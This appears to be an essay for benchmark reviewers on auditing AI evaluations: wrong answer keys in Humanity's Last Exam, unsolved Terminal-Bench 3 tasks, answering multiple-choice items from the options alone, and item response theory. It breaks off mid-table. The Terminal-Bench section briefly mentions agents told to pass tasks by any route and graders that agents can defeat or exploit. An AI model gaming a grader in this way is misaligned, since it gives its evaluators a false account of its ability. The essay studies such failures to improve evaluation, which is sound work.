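In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, used human review and an AI-based analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers or shows them to be misleading. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

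Phan and colleagues responded with their own figures. They had already audited two samples of 200 questions, letting the contributor reply whenever a reviewer disagreed. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. The second audit found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public benchmark, though with a sample of 200 the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. They then had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

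Most of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from how the two teams counted. When Phan and colleagues flagged every question on which even one expert dissented, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. They argue that a lone reviewer is too quick to call an answer wrong, and they report cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. This is fair, but 18% is still nearly one question in five, and the experts disagreed with those answers even after a process designed to settle disagreements.

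Their defence is weaker where they say that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, so outsiders can't confirm them from published work. This may well be true, and such questions do test knowledge that isn't online. But if only the contributor can confirm an answer and a model gives a different one, nobody else can tell which is wrong. Their own submission rules also required answers that experts in the field accept.

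These figures measure disagreement, which isn't always error, so none of them directly counts wrong answer keys. But they are consistent with the filter calculation, and so is HLE-Verified's finding that, where experts could settle the matter, wrong answers were more common than faulty questions. Phan and colleagues have since started HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that they update in response to error reports.

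### Terminal-Bench 3: what 125 unsolved tasks turned out to be

Agent tasks have more parts that can break, so a record of nothing but failures is even harder to interpret. In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, published an audit of Terminal-Bench 3 that addresses this problem in detail. Bercovich is one of the seven authors, so the audit comes partly from inside the project. It covers 1,081 proposals and 639 scored tasks, on which the project had logged $105,933 in agent costs. There were 28,801 runs of four kinds:

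- 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents
- 4,668 attempts by agents with instructions to pass by any available route
- 1,605 runs of the contributor's reference solution
- 1,309 empty submissions

No ordinary attempt had passed 125 of the tasks (20%). Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a fixed sequence of checks on each of these tasks, stopping at the first one that applied.

| Check, in order | Tasks | What should happen to the task |
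|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 | Repair the solution, the grader or the environment |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 | Make the environment work before using the result |
| The only demonstrated way to pass is to defeat the grader | 4 | Redesign or exclude |
| The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it | 78 | Keep as unsolved |
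| None of the above | 21 | Leave unresolved until there is more evidence |

For 47 of the 125 tasks (38%), the score of zero was not good evidence that agents lacked an ability. One of them, pipeline-tied-weights, has a pass rate of 0% because infrastructure failures ended all 18 ordinary attempts before the agent had done any substantial work. Another task, iron-codex, also has a pass rate of 0%, but its reference solution works, and half of the 33 failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output.

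The audit doesn't prove that the 78 surviving tasks are hard for a good reason, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues don't claim that it does. For 53 of them, the only evidence that the task is solvable is one run of the reference solution; the other 25 have two or more. A passing reference solution shows only that the grader accepts one solution, usually the one its author had in mind. The get_annotation task in SWE-bench Verified would have survived these checks, since the maintainers' own fix passes. Some agents also spent most of their time installing software and doing similar chores, so they may have failed before they reached the part meant to be hard.

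The labels are fairly stable. Moving the 50% threshold for infrastructure faults to nearby values changed the result for only one to three tasks, and all twelve labels that the team tried to overturn held up. Agreement among automated judges is weak evidence that they are right. On 53 disputed runs, a panel of these judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority verdict matched a human's label only 41 times. If both figures cover the same runs, the judges unanimously disagreed with the human at least seven times.

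### Pass rates of rejected proposals

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked at 555 proposals that the project had closed without accepting, most often because the task was too easy. For the proposals that had been run, they compared the average pass rate of ordinary attempts across the reasons for rejection.

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
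| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Grader that an agent could exploit | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent environment | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 17% |
| Grader tied too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

A high pass rate is a reasonable sign that a task is too easy, but a low pass rate is nearly useless for telling a hard task from a defective one. A project that accepted every task with a pass rate of at most 20% would let in most of the ambiguous proposals and most of the broken ones, assuming that individual rates cluster around these averages. Tasks with exploitable graders have pass rates in the middle of the range, which would not look unusual to a reviewer, so finding them requires a separate attempt to cheat the grader.

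These figures are rougher than those from the audit of the 125 tasks, because a language model read each review discussion only once and assigned a single main reason, even where a proposal had several faults. The overall pattern is still probably right. Of the 349 rejected tasks that agents had attempted, only about 31% had a pass rate above one half, and about 42% had a pass rate of 20% or less. Terminal-Bench reviewers therefore rejected many tasks that agents usually failed.

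For tasks that agents sometimes pass, the amount of work needed may be a finer measure of difficulty. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues took the shortest successful attempt at each of 346 such tasks. The median length of these attempts was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks with low pass rates and 12,388 for the other 129. If we pick one task at random from each group, there is a 75% chance that the one with the low pass rate took more tokens.

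Part of this difference may be an artefact. When agents pass a task often, there are more successful attempts, and the shortest of twenty will tend to be shorter than the shortest of two, even if the tasks are equally demanding. Using the median length of all successful attempts would avoid this problem.

### Difficulty that comes from something missing

The easiest way to get a task past a model filter is to remove something from it. Some task writers delete words from a working prompt. Bercovich also blames many underspecified tasks on people who build a task with an AI and then remove pieces of the solution without checking whether a solver could reconstruct them. Bercovich objects to puzzles with misleading hints too, because they are tricky rather than hard in the way relativity is.

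Tasks can also be hard for the wrong reasons by accident. An agent may do the work correctly but fail because it put a dollar sign in a number-only field. The task then measures whether the agent follows a format, which is rarely what the contributor wanted to test. In Humanity's Last Exam, models often got a question right once someone had cleaned up its mathematical notation or replaced an image with text. The organisers also told reviewers to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator, since the models used to filter questions didn't have one.

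Tasks that are difficult because of their length are harder to judge. A contributor can string together twenty easy jobs so that an agent is likely to fail at least one. Bercovich accepts this if the task is meant to test how well the agent coordinates the jobs. Otherwise, if the agent gets 90 parts right and misses five, the task should probably consist of those five.

Bercovich's most practical suggestion is to have the contributor state in advance what will make the task hard, and then to read the failed attempts. Suppose a contributor says the hard part is finding a subtle fault in a database, but every agent finds the fault and then fails because it saved the report in the wrong folder. The contributor was wrong about what the task tests, so either the task or the claim about its difficulty has to change.

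Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a more controlled test, which they have not yet run. They would fix the model, its tools, its budget and everything else about the task, write a series of hints in advance, and add them step by step over repeated attempts. For the database task, the hints might look like this:

1. The fault affects only records from before 2019.
2. The fault is in the way the system converts dates.
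3. Compare the stored dates with the original log files and correct those that differ by one day.

If agents fail a task without hints but nearly always succeed after the first hint, the original failure may have come from missing context. The difficulty is probably more robust if they succeed only after the third hint.

The test is worth running, but a short hint can contain the whole insight. Many mathematical problems are hard because the solver has to find the right quantity to look at, and they become easy once somebody names it. A reviewer should therefore also ask whether the solver could have worked out the hint from the supplied material. In the database task, an agent could discover the importance of 2019 by examining the records, so needing that hint would reflect a real weakness. If the contributor had chosen 2019 arbitrarily and left no trace of it in the files, even a skilled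 agent could not work it out.

### Difficulty ratings go out of date

A task that is hard for models today may be easy for them next year, whereas a wrong answer key stays wrong until someone fixes it. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, no model that Phan and colleagues tested reached 14%. In September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the early ones, because the organisers reselected the questions, but most of the increase must reflect better models.

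Firms that compare models replace their benchmarks accordingly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the firm tests models, now lists Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 under "legacy evaluations". The firm's main index uses HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead.

As models improve, defective questions also account for a growing share of their failures. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models never give that answer. A model that solves half of the other questions fails 55% of the benchmark, and fewer than one in five of those failures are due to a wrong key. A model that solves 95% of the other questions fails 14.5% of the benchmark, and more than two thirds of those failures are due to a wrong key, so a question it fails is more likely to have a wrong key than to be hard.

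A reviewer who rates a task as non-trivial should therefore record the date, the models, the number of attempts and whether the models had search or other tools. People often described the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as "too hard for AI", but many no longer are. A record that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each failed a given question once, without tools, in late 2024 remains accurate and helps a later reader decide when to test the question again.

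## Guessing answers from multiple-choice options

Every multiple-choice item includes the correct answer among its options. This makes grading easy and exact, but a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer itself, and sometimes without being given the question.

### Blind guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the items and picks one of the k options at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and 1/k of the second, so its expected score is

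score = q + (1 − q)/k

Rearranging this gives the usual correction for guessing:

q = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 40% with four options means that the model answers q = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of the questions without guessing. With ten options, the same score gives q = (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 33%. If the score is below 1/k, the chance level with k options, q is negative. Either the model was unlucky or it picks some wrong option more often than chance would predict.

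The correction never changes how models rank on a benchmark where all items have the same number of options, because a higher score always gives a higher q. It matters when comparing or averaging scores across tasks with different formats.

The formula gives expected scores, but on small tasks a model's actual score can be far from the expected one by chance. On a task with 20 four-option items, a random guesser gets 5 right on average but has a 1.4% chance of getting at least 10. In a benchmark of 200 such tasks, it would score 50% or more on about three. Anyone searching the results for surprising abilities would probably find an apparent one. With 200 items per task, the chance of guessing at least half correctly is negligible.

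Lucky guesses also make a model filter less reliable. If five models guess on a five-option item that none of them can solve, the chance that all five miss it is (4/5)⁵ = 33%. A filter that requires every model to fail would therefore throw out two thirds of such items. If the filter tolerates one correct answer, like the one that Phan and colleagues used for Humanity's Last Exam, 74% of them get through, but so may an item that one of the five models can really solve.

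### Informed guessing

The correction assumes that all the options look equally likely to a model that doesn't know the answer, which is seldom true. A model that knows none of the answers but can always tell that two of the four options are absurd will score about 50% by guessing between the other two. Its corrected score will be about 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers.

Weak distractors (wrong options) are only one source of clues. Question writers tend to word the correct answer most carefully, so it is often the longest. Style can also reveal the correct answer. In HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model may be able to tell the two apart.

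The position of the correct answer can also be a clue. If a contributor puts the correct answer third in 40% of the items, a model that always picks the third option scores 40%. Shuffling the options fixes this, but models also tend to favor certain positions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, CircularEval, which presents each item once for every rotation of its options and gives credit only if the model is right every time. For a four-option item, this cuts the chance of success by blind guessing from 1/4 to 1/256.

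A model can also infer the question from the options. Given only "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the question was which of them is a renewable resource, and chose trees.

### The choices-only test

To find out how much the options give away, a reviewer can show them to a model without the question:

1. Remove the question and any passage or picture that goes with it, leaving only the options.
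2. Tell the model that the question is missing and ask it to pick the most likely answer anyway.
3. Decide how to score refusals and invalid answers. Counting each as a random guess (0.25 points with four options) is fairer than counting it as wrong.
4. Compare the score with the chance level and with the score from always picking the most common letter in the answer key.
5. Run the same items with the question included, to see how much the question adds.
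6. For items the model got right without the question, read its reasoning or ask it what it thinks the question was.

The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of labelling how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In 2018, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. The classifiers could often predict the label, even though it is defined by the hypothesis's relation to the premise. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the label in their wording, known as annotation artifacts. For example, someone who has to contradict a sentence is likely to use "not" or "nobody".

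Those classifiers had to learn the artifacts from the dataset's training examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed in *Artifacts or Abduction* that a language model can exploit the choices with only a handful of examples in its prompt. They ran the choices-only test with four models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), all with four options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag.

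The team then tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the items. They kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. This rules out simple memorisation of the letter, though a model that had seen the items with the options in another order would also score poorly on this test.

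Another explanation was that some options look right on their own. To test this, the team showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing the options.

The last explanation was that the models reconstruct the question from the options. The team had Llama 2 write a question to fit each set of ARC options and then answer its own question. They examined 50 cases in which Llama 2 chose the right option this way. In 43 of these, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. In 50 cases in which it chose a wrong option, none of its questions meant the same as the original.

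For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. These are some of the choices-only scores, where the chance level is 25%:

| Model | ARC | ARC with reasoning | MMLU | MMLU with reasoning |
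|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the answer options and not the questions. After correcting for guessing, this is equivalent to knowing 41% of the answers. Reasoning helped in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with most of them when the models could see the question. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option changed the scores by a few points at most.

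### Flawed items or legitimate inference

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) think such scores point to a basic fault in the multiple-choice format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen in training. Their benchmarks included *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, and GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. The last column shows the model's scores after the correction for guessing.

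| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with pictures) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Chandak and colleagues argue that a multiple-choice item only tests whether a model can separate a correct answer from some wrong ones, whereas people use language models to produce answers. That seems right, but training on a benchmark's own items reveals patterns that an ordinary test-taker would miss. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. They also accept that a model that can exploit the options doesn't necessarily do so when it is given the question.

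The opposing view is that some choices-only successes require the skill the item is meant to test. Balepur and colleagues (2025) read 180 explanations that models wrote for their answers to ARC items, half of them for correct answers. Some explanations relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When they tried to guess the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Explanations with shallow clues were significantly more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but not on MMLU.

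A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer. The team ran three checks. In one, they planted an obvious oddity in the options, such as a duplicate, and the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. This is some evidence that the explanations are accurate, but it doesn't prove it.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) has three strong models vote on the answer from the options alone and guess the question. It counts an item as having a harmful shortcut only if the models get the answer right and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models could solve 83% of the items from the options, but only 6% had a harmful shortcut. Across twelve benchmarks, models that saw the full items did no better on items with shortcuts (73% on average) than on the others (77%).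 Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models.

The rule is probably too lenient. A model that has seen an item in training can also recover its question from the options, and *BenchMarker* found 47% of TruthfulQA online. A correct guess at the question is then as much evidence of leakage as of reasoning. Even without leakage, a model's reconstruction can rest on knowledge of how people write tests. Gemini considered aluminum, the only metal among the options, but chose trees, partly because questions about renewable resources are common in schools. That choice took some science, since the model had to know that trees are renewable, but it also relied on familiarity with what teachers tend to ask.

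The importance of a model's ability to answer from the options alone depends on what the score is meant to show. An item that the model solves by reconstructing the question is still decent evidence that it knows school science. The same item fails as a test of whether the model can understand a difficult question or a long passage, because the model didn't need either. A high choices-only score is a reason to look at the items, and reviewers should use the contributor's statement of what the task tests to decide which ones to change.

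Replacing a single option can be enough to stop a model from guessing the answer. In one ARC item, the task was to choose which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

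### More options and better distractors

The obvious remedy is to add options. *MMLU-Pro* raised the number from MMLU's four to ten, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, and also removed easy and faulty questions. Scores depended less on the wording of the prompt, varying by about 2% across 24 prompts, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU.

In 2026, Balepur and colleagues tested ten models, which averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 72% and 59%, so MMLU-Pro's lower chance level accounts for only about 3 points of the 16-point drop. The rest must come from harder questions, more tempting distractors or new faults.

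The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, introduced new faults. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and that the share in which a supposedly wrong option was correct rose from 10% to 22%. These estimates are rough because they come from language models that agree only moderately well with human annotators. In one clear case, a question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. The extra options also gave more clues to the correct answer. Chandak's classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though random guessing would score much lower on MMLU-Pro.

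Replacing implausible distractors with more tempting ones makes a second correct answer more likely, because a tempting wrong option tends to be closer to the truth. For *Healthy LLMs?*, a public-health benchmark from the UK Health Security Agency, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) had a language model write over 8,000 questions from government guidance, each with one correct answer and six distractors. Another automated step removed questions that seemed faulty. Human experts then checked a random sample of 800 and judged about 5.5% to be ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, a distractor was as good as the official answer.

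A model that knows the guidance perfectly but has to choose between two equally good answers on 5.5% of the items will get about half of those right and score around 97% overall, which Harris and colleagues give as the benchmark's ceiling. On the invalid items in their test set, the 24 models averaged 60%, roughly what one would expect if most of those items had two good answers. About one item in eighteen is unsound, but this is hard to see from a total score such as GPT-4.5's 92.9%.

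Reducing the number of options doesn't solve the problem either. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could do well by spotting the odd one out among four options, so its creators released a version with only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues still scored 83% on that version without the questions, against a chance level of 50%. Asking a strong model to rewrite the options is not a reliable fix. When three models tried to repair TruthfulQA items using a list of the items' writing faults, they introduced at least one new fault in 56% to 68% of the items.

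Eltahir and colleagues get better distractors without writing new ones. They combine the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. With five four-option questions, the model chooses from 20 options and can use each only once. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, but one that picked the least bad of four options may now choose the answer to another question.

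They call the resulting loss the elimination credit. On QuALITY, a benchmark about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4% to 46.7%. Weak models had therefore gained much more from elimination than strong ones. To check whether the longer list was harder simply because of its length, the team also tried lists of the same length in which the wrong options were answers to questions about other passages. Every model did at least as well on these as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length didn't cause the drop.

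Pooling takes little effort, but it needs several questions on the same material. It can also introduce a second correct answer, since an option written for one question may answer another. Eltahir and colleagues had three models check for second correct answers and flagged a question when two of them found one.

### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This is easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

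They tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where software can check free answers exactly. They used Scott's π to measure how well each grading method agreed with this check, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A small matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice grading reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the tested model couldn't solve without options. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as those graders agreed with each other.

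Switching from multiple choice to answer matching lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the rankings of several models. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models give longer responses to multiple-choice questions. They often solve the problem first, then go through the options one by one if their answer isn't among them.

The main drawback of removing the options is that many multiple-choice questions become unusable, because they make no sense alone ("Which of the following is true?") or have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their items when they filtered these out, and the remaining items were skewed towards science and mathematics. This is less of a problem for a new proposal, because the contributor can write the question to stand alone from the start. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether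 a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several.

The public-health benchmark also has a free-answer version, in which a language model checks responses against the official guidance. Scores were 17 to 63 points lower than on the multiple-choice version, with GPT-4.5 falling from 93% to 59%. Some of the fall is unrelated to guessing, because a free answer can also fail for adding advice that isn't in the guidance. But the correction for guessing would have lowered GPT-4.5's multiple-choice score by only about one point.

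### The guessing parameter

Psychologists who analyse exams estimate the effect of guessing separately for each item. Their method, item response theory, models the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as a function of ability. In the three-parameter version, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies to language models, the formula is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

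Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The parameter a determines how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. The guessing parameter c is the probability that a very weak model gets the item right. When ability equals difficulty, σ is one half, so with c = 0.25 the model succeeds 62.5% of the time.

If σ(a(θ − b)) stands for the probability q that the model knows the answer, the formula becomes q + (1 − q)c. This is the correction for guessing, with c estimated from the data instead of fixed at 1/k. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, c is often below the chance level, so the name "guessing parameter" is slightly misleading. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test, found an item with c = 0 and suggested that a strong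 distractor attracted weaker students. The estimate can also be far too high. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated c at 0.75 for a multiple-choice question about scientific studies, whose text is available online.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a fourth parameter, d, for the probability that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the answer key:

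P(correct) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Together, c and d can help tell a good distractor from a second correct answer, which look much the same to anyone who sees only that many models got the item wrong. For a four-option item, one would expect roughly this:

| Item | Weak models (c) | Strong models (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | About 25% | Near 100% |
| Absurd distractors, or item leaked into training data | Well above 25% | Near 100% |
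| Tempting but clearly wrong distractor | Below 25% | Near 100% |
| Two equally good answers | About 25% | About 50% |
| Wrong key | About 25% | Near 0% |

Land and Bikel used this to look for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They fitted each item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the key, which suggests that the key may be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Some of the doubtful items had duplicate options, and others had answers that depended on a convention.

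These figures are less reliable than they look because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were really wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models, so an error those models share would count as a success for the method. A low d can also mean the item is sound but too hard for every model so far. The method is still a very good way to decide which items an expert should look at first. But it needs answers from many models of varying strength, so it suits finished benchmarks better than single proposals.

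### What to ask of a multiple-choice proposal

Reviewers should first ask contributors why the task needs options. If the question has one short answer and makes sense without options, a free answer matched to a reference is better evidence and costs about the same. Options are easier to justify when the task tests the skill of choosing between alternatives, as when a doctor decides between four treatments, or when correct free answers would vary too much to match to a reference.

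If a task keeps its multiple-choice options, the contributor should write a sentence for each distractor explaining what mistake would lead someone to choose it and why it is wrong. Absurd distractors will fail this test because no plausible mistake leads to them, and a second correct answer will often fail because the contributor can't explain why it is wrong. All the options should come from the same kind of writer, have similar length and grammar, and belong to the same category, and software can shuffle their order.

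A specialist who hasn't seen the answer key should then judge each option separately as right or wrong. In an ordinary trial, the specialist would pick only the best option, so a second correct answer could go unnoticed. For the atomic-number question, anyone who had to judge every option would have marked both "zero" and "does not change" as correct.

The reviewer should also ask for a choices-only test, in which several models see the options but not the question. One correct pick means little, because a guesser has a one in four chance with four options. Three independent guessers would all be right only 1.6% of the time, so an item that three models solve this way should be examined further. If their explanations mention an odd one out or a suspiciously precise number, the contributor should change the options. If the models reconstructed the question, the reviewer has to check whether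 the item is online and whether the task is supposed to test understanding of the question.

The proposal should state its chance level and include enough items to distinguish a model's score from guessing. With 20 four-option items, blind guessing has about a 4% chance of getting at least 9 right, so a model needs at least that many before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. If the options contain clues, that threshold is too low. The choices-only score is then a better baseline, and the contributor should report it next to the full score.

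## Rating scales with three classes and how ratings become decisions

Reviewers rate each proposed task on several criteria, and someone then uses the ratings to decide whether to keep the task, send it back or drop it. Many projects use scales with a good class, a bad class and an intermediate class. Most problems with these scales come from the intermediate class, because reviewers use it to mean quite different things.

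### Why three classes

On a scale with only two classes, a reviewer with doubts about a task has to pick a side. A small calculation shows what that can cost. Suppose the reviewer thinks a task is defective with probability p. Accepting a defective task does 10 units of harm, rejecting a sound one does 4, and asking a specialist, who will settle the matter, costs 1. The expected costs are:

- accept: 10p
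- reject: 4(1 − p)
- ask: 1

A reviewer who can only accept or reject should accept a task when 10p is less than 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that the task is defective. This lets in tasks with up to a 29% chance of being defective. A reviewer who can also ask a specialist should accept only below 10%, reject only above 75%, and ask in between. If the specialist cost 3 units, asking would never be worthwhile and two classes would be enough.

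With many classes, reviewers have to make distinctions they may not be able to repeat. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of the mathematics behind wireless communication, five specialists gave candidate questions numerical scores. In 168 cases the same specialist scored the same question more than once, and in 74 of these (44%) the scores conflicted. Some questions may have changed between scorings, and scores on a coarser scale might have conflicted just as often. Still, a one-point difference can't mean much if a specialist's own scores vary this much.

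Projects also tend to merge extra classes when they make decisions. OpenAI's developers rated SWE-bench items from 0 to 3, but the filter only separated ratings of 0 and 1 from ratings of 2 and 3. A project needs about as many classes as it has possible decisions about a proposal, which is usually three.

### What the middle class means

| What the reviewer means | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
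| Partly satisfied | The work is real, but few people do it | Decide whether that is good enough |
| Repairable | The answer depends on the year, and the question omits it | The contributor adds the year and a reviewer checks again |
| Unsure | A physicist suspects that a chemistry answer is wrong | Ask a chemist |

If the same label covers questions a reviewer is unsure about and questions in which a reviewer has found a flaw, questions can go to the wrong person. A contributor may change a correct answer because an unsure reviewer sent the question back. A second expert may spend an hour finding a missing year that the first had already noticed.

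In some projects, the middle class clearly means "repairable". Reviewers for *MTBBench* (2025), a benchmark of cancer care, could call a question good as it is, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of 380 bioengineering questions, experts voted to retain, revise or remove suspicious items. A few wrote "revise or remove" without choosing, and the organisers sensibly recorded this as a separate answer. They removed two questions and withheld 19 for revision.

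In other projects, the middle rating means "unsure". Two reviewers of *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites based on first-person video, rated the same 40 tasks acceptable, problematic or uncertain. Each accepted 38, and both accepted 36. The other four tasks each got one acceptable rating, and the second rating was problematic for one task and uncertain for three. The acceptance rate is 90% if "uncertain" counts as an objection and 97.5% if it doesn't.

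In *WorldAuditBench* (2026), where agents look for anomalies in three-dimensional scenes, "fail" and "uncertain" both lead to revision. This is cautious, but an uncertain reviewer may have found nothing to revise. HLE-Verified handled uncertainty better by keeping its doubtful questions apart, with a note on who could resolve them. *DataSpace* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, has reviewers record their confidence on a separate scale, so they can give a verdict and still express doubt about it.

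Classes that look like degrees of quality can actually be degrees of certainty. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) rates the premises behind criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers as definitely trivial (0), probably trivial (1) or definitely not trivial (2), where a trivial premise is one that is obviously true to a computer-science undergraduate. The scale has no "probably not trivial" class, so a rater who leans that way must choose either "definitely not trivial" or "probably trivial". The scale would also need rewriting for benchmark tasks, because an obviously true premise has little in common with a task that is too easy.

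The same team's five-point scale for whether a premise is true has "no verdict" as its midpoint. If one rater answers "definitely false" and another answers "definitely true", their average is "no verdict", even though both were certain.

### Results from three projects

Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 96 of the 240 tasks in the office-work benchmark EVOCOWORK. Two people independently rated each task on three criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied: whether the instructions were unambiguous, whether the reference answer was correct and complete, and whether it met the stated requirements. They then gave an overall verdict of Pass, Flag or Reject, and a third person settled disagreements.

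The result was 84 passes, 10 flags and 2 rejections. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 92 tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The team then revised and rechecked all 12 tasks that didn't pass. Seven had ambiguous instructions and five had reference answers that missed a stated requirement, so repairing them was reasonable. But "Reject" evidently meant little more than a stronger "Flag", and two classes would have led to the same decisions. If the 144 tasks outside the sample have faults at the same rate, about 18 of them went into the benchmark unrepaired.

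Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, describe an AI agent at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. Three engineers rated 30 of the roughly 600 tasks, with one engineer per task:

| Rating | Tasks |
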